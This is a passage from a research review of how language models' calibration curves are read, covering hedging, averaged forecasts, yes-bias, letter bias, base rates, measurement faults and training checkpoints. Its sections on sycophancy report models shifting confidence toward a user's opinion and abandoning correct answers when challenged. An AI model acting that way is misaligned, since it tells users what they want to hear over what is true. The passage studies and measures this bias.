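An analyst can separate the two explanations by plotting the individual forecasts before averaging them. A cautious model's individual forecasts should already produce a curve steeper than the diagonal. If averaging is the cause, the curve for individual forecasts should lie near the diagonal, and only the averages should look hedged. Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.1182 for single forecasts, but no curve or best multiplier for them.

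Random variation between runs may hide real caution in this check, because it makes some individual forecasts too extreme by chance and so flattens their curve. An analyst can remove most of this variation by giving the model identical evidence many times and averaging the log-odds of its forecasts. This averaging adds no evidence, so it would be a much less likely explanation for a slope above 1.

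The available evidence on single forecasts mostly points away from hedging. dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, asked GPT-4 for one forecast on each of 5,000 questions from Manifold, another prediction market. Events it gave a 20 per cent chance happened 35 to 40 per cent of the time, and events it gave an 80 per cent chance happened 60 to 75 per cent of the time. These forecasts were too extreme, even though GPT-4 had been through RLHF. Many of the questions were jokes or concerned strangers' private plans, so GPT-4 had little relevant information and should often have given probabilities closer to 50 per cent.

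*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting systems, reports that leading models' probabilities on prediction-market questions are higher than the observed frequencies, and that versions with extended reasoning have a higher ECE.

A comparison of models before and after preference optimisation also goes against the caution explanation. Leng and colleagues tested supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B against versions trained further with PPO and DPO respectively. The supervised models gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the further-trained models gave mostly high ones. The test used quiz questions with known answers, and raters may prefer more caution about the future. That would need separate evidence, because the reward models in the earlier section gave higher scores to confident answers.

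### A correction that made forecasts worse

In November 2026 some of the same researchers tried the √3 correction on a newer model. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. This time the correction raised the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

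| Forecast | Brier score | After multiplying log-odds by √3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIA system, single forecast | 0.1182 | not reported |
| AIA system, average of ten | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1, single forecast | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| GPT-5.1, average of ten | 0.1417 | not reported |

Each system's two scores can be compared with each other, but the systems answered different questions. An appendix to the later paper describes the corrected GPT-5.1 forecasts as averages, but the paper's definitions and its uncorrected score of 0.1517 both indicate that they were single forecasts.

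The simplest explanation for the difference is therefore that the correction worked on averages and failed on single forecasts. Random variation would make this more likely, because multiplying the log-odds of a forecast that is too extreme by chance makes its error worse. Averaging reduces the Brier score by the amount of variance it removes, so the scores in the table imply that repeated forecasts had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7 for the AIA system. Averaging GPT-5.1's ten forecasts and then multiplying the log-odds of the result by √3 would test this explanation directly.

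The model also changed, from o3 to GPT-5.1. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that rewarding models based on how events turned out can push their forecasts toward 0 or 100 per cent if training goes on long enough. If GPT-5.1 had more reinforcement learning of this kind than o3, it may hedge less for that reason. The questions were also newer, and the researchers gave equal weight to those from prediction markets and those from data series such as economic statistics.

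The prompt is a less likely explanation. It included a warning that GPT-5.1's score would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and left more for the correction to fix. It also required one to five "key uncertainties" with each forecast, so every response contained caveats, whatever its probability.

The failure is consistent with GPT-5.1 being slightly hedged, well calibrated or overconfident, but it makes strong hedging unlikely. Multiplying the log odds by √3 moves a forecast of 70 per cent to 81, which helps only if such events happen more than about 76 per cent of the time. That frequency corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.3, so √3 can fail even when a smaller multiplier would help. Yuan and colleagues don't test whether the increase of 0.0025 could be due to chance.

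The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* had already raised a related doubt, that the multiplier is an extra number the analyst has to choose. A value that works well on one set of questions may not suit another. The AIA team adopted √3 in advance to avoid fitting the multiplier to their own benchmark, but a fixed value can still be wrong for a new model.

### Do models know more than they state?

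If training makes a model state cautious probabilities, its internal activity might still contain better ones. Sarfati and colleagues looked for them with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. They trained each probe to predict whether the model's answer would be right.

The main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained for forecasting with a method based on RLVR. The questions were open-ended, so each confidence score refers to the model's own answer, and the scores give a top-answer curve. They were nearly calibrated below 50 per cent and too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 93 per cent were right 70 per cent of the time, and answers with a stated confidence of 75 per cent were right 44 per cent of the time. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

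But the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one was about 76 per cent for both. The probe had learned from answers marked right or wrong, so its better calibration may come only from a built-in recalibration. A separate test on mathematics makes this plausible. After the researchers recalibrated the stated confidence of a model trained to report it, its ECE was 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143.

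For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for stated confidence. The advantage remained after the researchers removed responses in which the model's reasoning included a probability. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage after a similar check was small enough to be due to chance.

GLM-4.5-Air therefore seems to have information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. This is a problem of resolution rather than hedging, so a multiplier can't fix it.

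### Forecasts of rare and common events

Many forecasting questions are about events that usually happen or usually don't, which makes hedging harder to recognise. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models on whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75 per cent were, but the average forecast was 66 per cent for Claude and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. Hedging would lower the average, because most of the true probabilities are above 50 per cent, but so would a general lean toward "no".

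We can tell these two faults apart from the forecasts below 50 per cent. These should be too high if the model is hedging, and too low, like its forecasts above 50 per cent, if it leans toward "no".

DeepSeek had a different problem on the same trials. It answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of them, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 it would have got by giving the overall completion rate every time. On a smaller set of trials that each model forecast six times, DeepSeek switched between 0 and 100 per cent on about a fifth. Four forecasts of 100 per cent and two of 0 would average 67 per cent, so an analyst who saw only the averages could easily think DeepSeek's forecasts were moderate.

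In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) studied events that were mostly unlikely. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on news questions, using proper scoring rules as rewards and omitting the division that makes GRPO forecasts too extreme. They then tested it on 965 new questions, of which 28.5 per cent resolved "yes". They sampled five forecasts per question and scored each separately, so averaging could not affect the curve.

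| Reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Log loss | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Rule that gives most weight to errors near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The rewards are all proper, but they produced different amounts of miscalibration. Training also moved many forecasts toward lower probabilities. The original model may have been hedging on unlikely events or biased toward "yes", and the ECE can't distinguish the two. The model's forecasts above 50 per cent would be too low if it was hedging and too high if it was biased toward "yes".

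The usual correction can also go in the wrong direction when events are rare. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremising should, strictly, move a forecast away from the event's prior probability, which needn't be 50 per cent. Suppose an event happens 20 per cent of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 40 per cent. Both have evidence that the event is more likely than usual, and together their evidence justifies a forecast of 64 per cent. Multiplying the log-odds of their average forecast by √3 instead lowers it to 33 per cent.

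## Asymmetric bias: leaning toward yes, the user or the model's own answer

A model with an asymmetric bias gives one side too much probability, whatever the question. That side can be the word "yes", an option's letter, the answer the user prefers or the answer the model has already given. In the simplest case, the bias adds a constant to that side's log-odds. The calibration curve for that side then lies below the diagonal throughout, and on log-odds axes it has a slope of 1 and a negative intercept.

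### Plotting one side at a time

The earlier example of a model biased toward "yes" showed that a top-answer curve can hide this bias, because the errors on the two sides largely cancel. They cancel less when one answer dominates. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes", so that at 80 per cent confidence its "yes" answers are right 60 per cent of the time and its "no" answers 92 per cent. If the two answers are equally common at that confidence, the curve has a point at 76 per cent, near the diagonal. If nine in ten are "yes", the point falls to 63 per cent, and an analyst might mistake the bias for extremity. Plotting one fixed event, such as "the answer is yes" or "the user's suggestion is right", avoids both missing the bias and mistaking it for extremity.

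The curve doesn't show why the model favours that side. An analyst can investigate the cause with a swap test, which keeps the question the same and changes only the feature the model may favour.

| Suspected bias | What to swap | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Toward a letter | The order of the options | The same letter gains, whatever option it stands for |
| Toward "yes" | "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" | "Yes" gets too much probability both times |
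| Wrong base rate | The same two wordings | "Yes" gets too much probability once and too little the other time |
| Toward the user | The opinion the user states | The probability follows the opinion |
| Toward the model's own answer | Whose message contains the answer | Confidence is higher when the message is the model's |

### Common words and option letters

Some of these biases come from pretraining. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a base model, sort texts into 14 categories. The categories were equally common, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a category more often when the category's name was more frequent on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

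The examples in a prompt also biased GPT-3's answers. When the prompt gave three positive film reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90 per cent of the test reviews negative. Zhao and colleagues found that such biases usually amounted to a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt, the model was 94 per cent accurate if it answered "positive" only when that word's probability was above 68 per cent, instead of the usual 50. This is a shift of about 0.75 in log-odds.

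*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which should have made both answers equally likely. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. However, this test can be misleading. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model judges whether one sentence supports another. If both sentences are "N/A", the model may reasonably answer yes, and the test would wrongly count that as bias.

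Reordering the options avoids the need for an empty input. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options. A model that always chooses the same option picks each letter once, so only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the letters' shares uneven. They prove that

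unevenness of all answers = share of questions where the choice changes × unevenness of the answers to those questions

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose one model changes its choice on 40 per cent of four-option questions and picks A in 40 per cent of its answers to them. Another changes its choice on only 10 per cent but picks A in 85 per cent of its answers to those. Both pick A 31 per cent of the time overall and have the same unevenness, 0.035, but the second model has a much stronger preference for the letter.

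Models changed their choices more often when they were less accurate, and mostly on questions where their two leading options had similar probabilities. The unevenness of their answers across letters had a different cause, which was the model's general preference for certain letters. Dividing out that preference reduced the unevenness, but the models changed their choices almost as often as before. Many of the changes come from uncertainty, so counting them is a poor way to measure letter bias, and the analyst has to check which letters gain answers.

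*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D. The option labelled D was always last, so this result doesn't show whether they avoided the letter or the position. Printing the labels out of order, for instance as D, B, A, C, would separate the two.

Later training can also add a letter bias. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. Training on two options shifted the models' answers toward A and B, while training on ten spread them more evenly than in the original models. A bias toward early letters is therefore consistent with training on short lists of options,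 but GPT-3's bias toward common words shows that a base model can favour some labels without such training.

### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models for a bias toward "yes". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. A second version replaces "true" with "false", which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". Other prompts contain invalid inferences, and for these the swap changes the right answer from "no" to "yes".

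| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 94% | 10% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 80% | 66% |

The first two columns give valid and invalid inferences equal weight, while the overall figure weights them by their actual numbers. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to almost everything, though its overall accuracy alone would suggest only that it reasons poorly. Only 9 of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both valid and invalid inferences.

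The direction of the bias seems to be a poor clue to a model's training. Among the six Qwen3 models, those with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned toward "yes", and those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned toward "no". Models from one family are usually trained in broadly similar ways, so a single training method is unlikely to explain both directions.

These results also record only the models' answers, not their probabilities. The models always gave their more likely answer, so one that put 51 per cent on "yes" every time would look as biased as one that put 99 per cent on it. Yet if half the right answers were "yes", the model at 51 per cent would be almost perfectly calibrated. To measure the bias, an analyst needs the probability of "yes" under both wordings.

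The wording of the negative question also matters. Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" with "not correct" and "invalid" with "not valid". Accuracy was 52 per cent with the single words and 34 per cent with "not", probably because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" are therefore better for reversing a question.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts and concluded that in English they are biased toward answering "no". Survey respondents tend to do the opposite and agree with whatever statement they read, a habit that language models could have learned from human text. When Braun turned a choice between two named options into a yes-or-no question, the second option, now "no", received between 31 and 203 per cent more answers. The results in German and Polish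 showed no clear pattern.

But the original wording always listed the option that became "yes" first, so a preference for the first option could have produced the same result. Braun's English counts allow a more direct test, because the models also answered "Do you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" about the same statements. An unbiased model should say "yes" to half of these questions in total. GPT-4o said "yes" 49 per cent of the time, but the other four models said it between 60 and 65 per cent of the time, which suggests a bias toward "yes".

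### A base rate the model didn't expect

A calibrated model can acquire a one-sided curve without any change to its weights. This happens when "yes" is rarer or more common in the test than the model assumes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event given some evidence are

odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely it would be if the event were true than if it were false. If this is the same in the test as in the cases the model learned from, only the prior odds are wrong, and taking logarithms gives

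log-odds of observed frequency = log-odds of stated probability + (log-odds of true base rate − log-odds of assumed base rate)

The part in brackets is the same for every question, so it becomes the intercept, and the slope stays at 1. Suppose a model's prior for "yes" is 50 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the answers are "yes". The prior odds should have been 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so all the stated odds are four times too high and the intercept is −1.39.

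| Stated probability | Stated odds | Correct odds | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 20% | 1/4 | 1/16 | 6% |

The slope can also change if the evidence means something different in the test. For example, choosing questions with misleading clues would weaken the evidence as well as change the base rate.

A wrong base rate and a bias toward the word "yes" can produce identical calibration curves, but reversing the question distinguishes them. A model that overestimates how often clinical trials are completed will give "yes" too much probability when asked whether a trial will be completed, and too little when asked whether it will fail to be completed. A model biased toward the word "yes" will give it too much probability both times.

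The two faults can also occur together. If the intercept for "yes" is −1.4 with the original wording and 0.2 with the reversed one, their average, −0.6, is due to the bias toward the word "yes". Half the difference, 0.8, is due to the wrong base rate. This split assumes that both slopes are close to 1 and that the model understands both wordings equally well.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It distorts calibration by adding to the log-odds of whichever answer the user favours. A calibration curve for "yes" may not show this, because some users favour "yes" and others "no". The analyst should instead plot the probability of the answer the user suggested.

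Removing the user's opinion from the prompt shows how far it shifts the model's confidence, but some or all of that shift may be justified, because the opinion is also evidence. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and the user's suggestion raises one of them to 73 per cent. The model is perfectly calibrated if users are right 73 per cent of the time on such questions.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by attributing the same opinion either to a third person or to the user. Models were asked to forecast how conversations would end and judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds toward the stated opinion.

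| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 raises 50 per cent to 76, while a shift of 0.08 raises it only to 52. GPT-4o-mini therefore responded to opinions mostly regardless of who held them, while the two Llama models responded to the user's opinion but not the third person's. The control isn't perfect, since a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

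Agreeing with the user can also improve a forecast by accident. Atwell and colleagues found that when a model had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion usually moved it closer to the answer given by Bayes' rule. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that Brier scores tended to be better when users made suggestions. The researchers refitted the confidence estimates each time they changed the share of correct suggestions, which could have adjusted the estimates for how reliable the user was.

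The best evidence linking sycophancy to a stage of training comes from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 MMLU questions that every copy had answered correctly and challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised tuning and 32 per cent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, the final stage.

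The DPO data contained almost no examples of this behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons, and the model never gave in to a false claim in those 11. The behaviour seems to come from the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO rewards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones.

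The results of reversing the labels support this explanation. Training on these comparisons alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, but the rate was only 0.6 per cent when the smaller model's responses were labelled as the chosen ones. Supervised training on the chosen responses, without the rejected ones, raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, whose developers drew responses from a larger pool of models, the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage, but it more than doubled when Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with responses from the two Qwen models. Sycophancy is therefore better evidence about the preference data than about whether a model was trained with DPO. The experiment counted changed answers and didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show how far the calibration curve moved.

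A calibration test can miss a model's bias toward agreeing with the user if the questions don't include a user's opinion. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with wrong answers, then tested it on 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions. Its ECE was 0.103, up from 0.097 before training, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The training may have been too weak, since the model had often resisted the wrong answers at the start. But even a very sycophantic model could pass this test, because the questions contained no opinion for it to agree with.

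### Trusting its own answer

The earlier comparison of tuning and chat templates found that the template itself adds overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed that this happens partly because models rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. They showed six instruction-tuned models an MMLU question with an answer, placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked each model how likely the answer was to be right, and repeated this for all four options.

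| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its own message, six open models | Same, GPT-5.2 | ECE, own message | ECE, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Written percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The ECE columns are averages for the six open models. The gap also appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a similar effect with a different method. Models became more confident in their first answer when they could still see it, and further experiments suggested that they weren't simply copying it.

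The gap may overstate the bias in ordinary use. A model normally writes the option it assigns the highest probability, so an answer's presence in its own message is some evidence that the answer is right. In the MMLU experiment, three of the four answers placed there were wrong, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the model hadn't written them. The wording also differed slightly, since one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer".

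Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend the swap as a remedy. After the model answers, a developer can include the answer in the user's message in a new prompt and ask for a confidence score there. This requires no training or access to the model's weights. With phrases, the average ECE fell below the base models' 0.34, but the other two measures remained worse than the base models'.

The remedy reduces the overconfidence without removing it. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence scores for a question should add up to 100 per cent. The totals averaged between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers were in the assistant's message, depending on how the models gave their confidence, and between 135 and 243 per cent when they were in the user's. Because most of the answers were wrong, lowering every score by the same amount would also have improved the ECE, so the improvement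 doesn't prove that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment can't show which stage of training caused the bias, or whether training caused it at all, because the researchers swapped the messages only in instruction-tuned models. They contrast the result with sycophancy, which should have made the models more confident in the user's answers. But the user in these prompts asked about an answer without claiming to believe it. A developer who uses the remedy should avoid adding phrases like "I think the answer is B", which could replace the model's bias toward its own answers with a bias toward the user's.

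## Testing whether training caused the shape

A calibration curve can be evidence that training distorted a model's probabilities, but not proof, because every shape has other possible causes. Averaging several forecasts can make a model look hedged, and an unexpected base rate can make it look biased toward "yes". Swap tests, which change the question, separate some of these explanations. To show that training is the cause, an analyst must rule out faults in the measurement and the test, then compare versions of the model that differ only in their training.

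### Random error looks like extremity

Suppose a model would be calibrated if it stated log-odds of t for each question, but it makes a random error e and states s = t + e instead. If t and e are independent, bell-shaped and centred on zero, then among the questions with stated log-odds of s

average t = s × variance of t ÷ (variance of t + variance of e)

If t and e have equal spread, the fraction is one half. A stated 90 per cent, which is 2.2 in log-odds, corresponds to an average of 1.1, or 75 per cent. This matches the example of extremity in the first section, although nothing pushed the model toward extreme answers. The observed frequency would be slightly lower, about 73 per cent if t and e both have a standard deviation of 1, because averaging probabilities gives a result closer to 50 per cent than averaging log-odds does.

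The slope falls because moderate values of t are more common than extreme ones, so more of the answers at 90 per cent reached that level through an upward error than through a downward one.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to reconcile two findings in psychology. People seemed underconfident when researchers sorted their judgements by true probability, but overconfident when researchers sorted them by stated probability, as a calibration curve does. Adding random error to calibrated judgements can produce both patterns from the same data.

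Harvey (1997) objected that this account uses "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction matters a great deal for diagnosis, because a reward that favours extreme answers and an unsteady way of stating confidence need different remedies. It matters little to someone relying on answers given with 90 per cent confidence that are right 75 per cent of the time.

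An analyst can estimate the effect of random error by asking the model each question several times. If the stated log-odds have a total variance of 4, and the variance between repeats of the same question is 1, random error alone would lower the slope to about 0.75. If the measured slope is 0.45, correcting for random error gives 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6, so something else must explain why the slope is still below 1. Token confidence barely changes when the prompt stays the same, so the analyst has to vary the wording to estimate its random error.

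Repeats can't reveal an error the model makes every time it sees a question. Preference optimisation can create such errors if raters respond to an answer's style, as in the earlier example, so training can cause what looks like noise on a curve.

### Harder questions make a model look overconfident

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on questions with exactly controllable difficulty. The test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for each guess.

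On the hardest questions, which used a 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent but the true probability was 9.6 per cent, so they were about 25 points overconfident. The same models were about 12 points underconfident on the easiest questions, which used a 20-year range, with an average confidence of 80.5 per cent and a true probability of 92.0 per cent.

Michael and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean, with confidence acting as a noisy signal of accuracy. For some models, a simpler explanation is that confidence hardly responded to difficulty. They fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, where a slope of 1 means that confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and the average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also had a lower average ECE (0.037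 compared with 0.150), although reinforcement learning on correct answers should make probabilities more extreme. The reasoning and chat models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish what reinforcement learning does.

A single model can be underconfident on standard tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models' estimates of their own success with their accuracy on both kinds of task. For all 12, estimates derived from the models' ratings of effort moved toward overconfidence on the hard tasks. One Llama model's estimates went from 12 points too low to 6 points too high. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

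If one lab tests a base model on easy questions and another tests its chat version on hard ones, the chat version could look much more overconfident even if training left the model's confidence unchanged.

### Faults in the test

Memorised questions can hide overconfidence. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a model that has memorised a test item gives the correct continuation a very high probability. Suppose a model states an average confidence of 98 per cent for 300 ordinary answers but gets only 240 right, making it 18 points overconfident. If the same bin also contains 300 memorised answers, all correct, accuracy rises to 90 per cent and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

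A model can memorise test items at any stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for test text in the data from OLMo 3's later training. They found an overlap of 7 to 30 per cent for six of 15 tests, including two on mathematics and two on code. A curve that rises at the right-hand end after supervised tuning might therefore reflect memorisation.

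*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests for memorisation by pairing each question with a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the question rather than learned the skill should do better on the original than on the paraphrase. An analyst can plot a calibration curve for each version. Rewording alone can change confidence, so it helps to make the same comparison on questions written after the model's training ended.

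Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect and make a calibrated model look extreme. If 5 per cent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are reversed at random, the observed frequency for a stated probability p is 0.95p + 0.05(1−p). A stated 90 per cent falls to 86, a stated 99 per cent falls to 94, and no bin can exceed 95. The distortion in log-odds grows with confidence, so the observed log-odds are 83 per cent of the stated ones at 90 per cent but only 60 per cent at 99 per cent. A model that becomes more certain for good reason can therefore look more extreme after training even though the key hasn't changed.

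*The Alignment Paradox* checked whether acceptable answers had been marked wrong. Two annotators examined 500 answers marked wrong that released chat models had given with at least 95 per cent confidence, and confirmed 493 as factual errors. The other seven included "Woodstock" as Winston Churchill's birthplace, where the answer key had "Blenheim Palace". So few doubtful cases can't explain why the chat models made at least ten times as many confident errors as their base versions.

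Mixing topics can hide miscalibration completely. In one example, a model answers equal numbers of chemistry and law questions at each confidence level.

| Stated probability | Right, chemistry | Right, law | Right, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 92% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | 90% |

The combined curve lies on the diagonal, with an ECE of zero, while each topic has an ECE of almost 9 points. If three quarters of the questions were about chemistry, the combined curve would fall below the diagonal, and the model would look overconfident. Xenopoulos and colleagues built their plotting tool so that an analyst can select such subgroups and draw a curve for each.

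Weather forecasters have had the same trouble with another diagnostic plot, the rank histogram. They sort the results of repeated model runs from lowest to highest and record where the actual outcome falls in that order. Reliable forecasts should make every position equally common, which gives a flat histogram. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), the meteorologist Thomas Hamill warned that unreliable forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. Forecasts that are sometimes too warm and sometimes too cold raise the ends of the histogram, and forecasts that are too spread out raise the middle, so the two errors can cancel out. Hamill also warned that errors in the observations can make the shape misleading, as wrong answer keys do for a language model's calibration curve.

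### Comparing checkpoints of one model

The best starting point for a causal claim is a series of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training. Several developers publish such series. The table combines the descriptions in *Represented but misread* (2026), *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) and the paper by Karouzos and colleagues.

| Model | Published stages, in order |
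|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Base, supervised tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, supervised tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Base, supervised tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Base, Think's supervised tuning, its own supervised tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Base, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, supervised tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment |

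Supervised tuning of the OLMo 3 Instruct model starts from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, so comparing Instruct with the base model measures the combined effect of two rounds of tuning on different data, not the effect of the Instruct tuning alone.

The analyst should test every checkpoint on the same questions with the same plain prompt, and use the same kind of confidence and grading rule throughout. The analyst can repeat the test with the chat template to measure its effect separately. At each stage, the analyst fits a slope and an intercept, and calculates intervals for both and for how much each has changed since the previous stage.

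A program can estimate these intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples the questions repeatedly, refits both checkpoints' slopes on each sample, and records the difference. Using the same sample for both checkpoints usually narrows the interval, because an unusually hard sample affects them both. If several questions share a passage or template, the program should draw them as a group. Hamill similarly notes that significance tests on weather data need cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent.

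Detecting a small change in slope takes many questions. With 2,000 questions spread like those in the first section's table, the difference between two slopes of about 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1 if the estimates are independent.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used such intervals to track a different ability across OLMo 3's training stages, that of telling sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones. The score was 0.44 after supervised tuning, 0.39 after DPO and 0.53 after the first round of RLVR. The intervals for supervised tuning and DPO just touched, at 0.42, while the interval for RLVR began at 0.51. The score therefore clearly rose at the RLVR stage, but determining whether DPO lowered it requires an interval for the difference between the supervised tuning and DPO scores.

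Training also changes accuracy, so the analyst should compare confidence on questions of matched difficulty. A separate model's success rate can sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. Using the success rate of one of the checkpoints being compared can bias the result. Suppose a base model has an even chance of getting each question right, and the analyst keeps only the questions it got right on one attempt. Its accuracy on that attempt is 100 per cent, but an identical copy would get only about half of them right, and the analyst might blame training for the fall.

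Another option is to keep only the questions on which two checkpoints give the same answer. Their accuracy on these questions is identical, so a rise in average confidence can't be due to better answers. However, these questions tend to be easier than the rest, so the rise may be larger or smaller on the whole test.

Tülu 3's checkpoints show how its confidence changed at each stage of training. As an earlier section described, supervised tuning more than doubled the number of answers it gave with at least 95 per cent confidence. The results in *The Alignment Paradox* show that these answers rose further, to 24.1 per cent of all answers after DPO and 28.5 per cent after RLVR. Of these confident answers, 88 per cent were right after DPO and 87 per cent after RLVR. DPO accounts for 46 per cent of the added confident errors and RLVR for 29 per cent. Answers were about three tokens long at every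 stage, so length can't explain the trend.

These figures cover only the top of the scale, so we can't calculate a slope from them. The paper's tables also give three different totals for the base model's confident errors (23, 38 and 63) on the same number of questions. The ratio of the final count to the base count is therefore uncertain, but the steady rise over the later stages doesn't depend on the base count.

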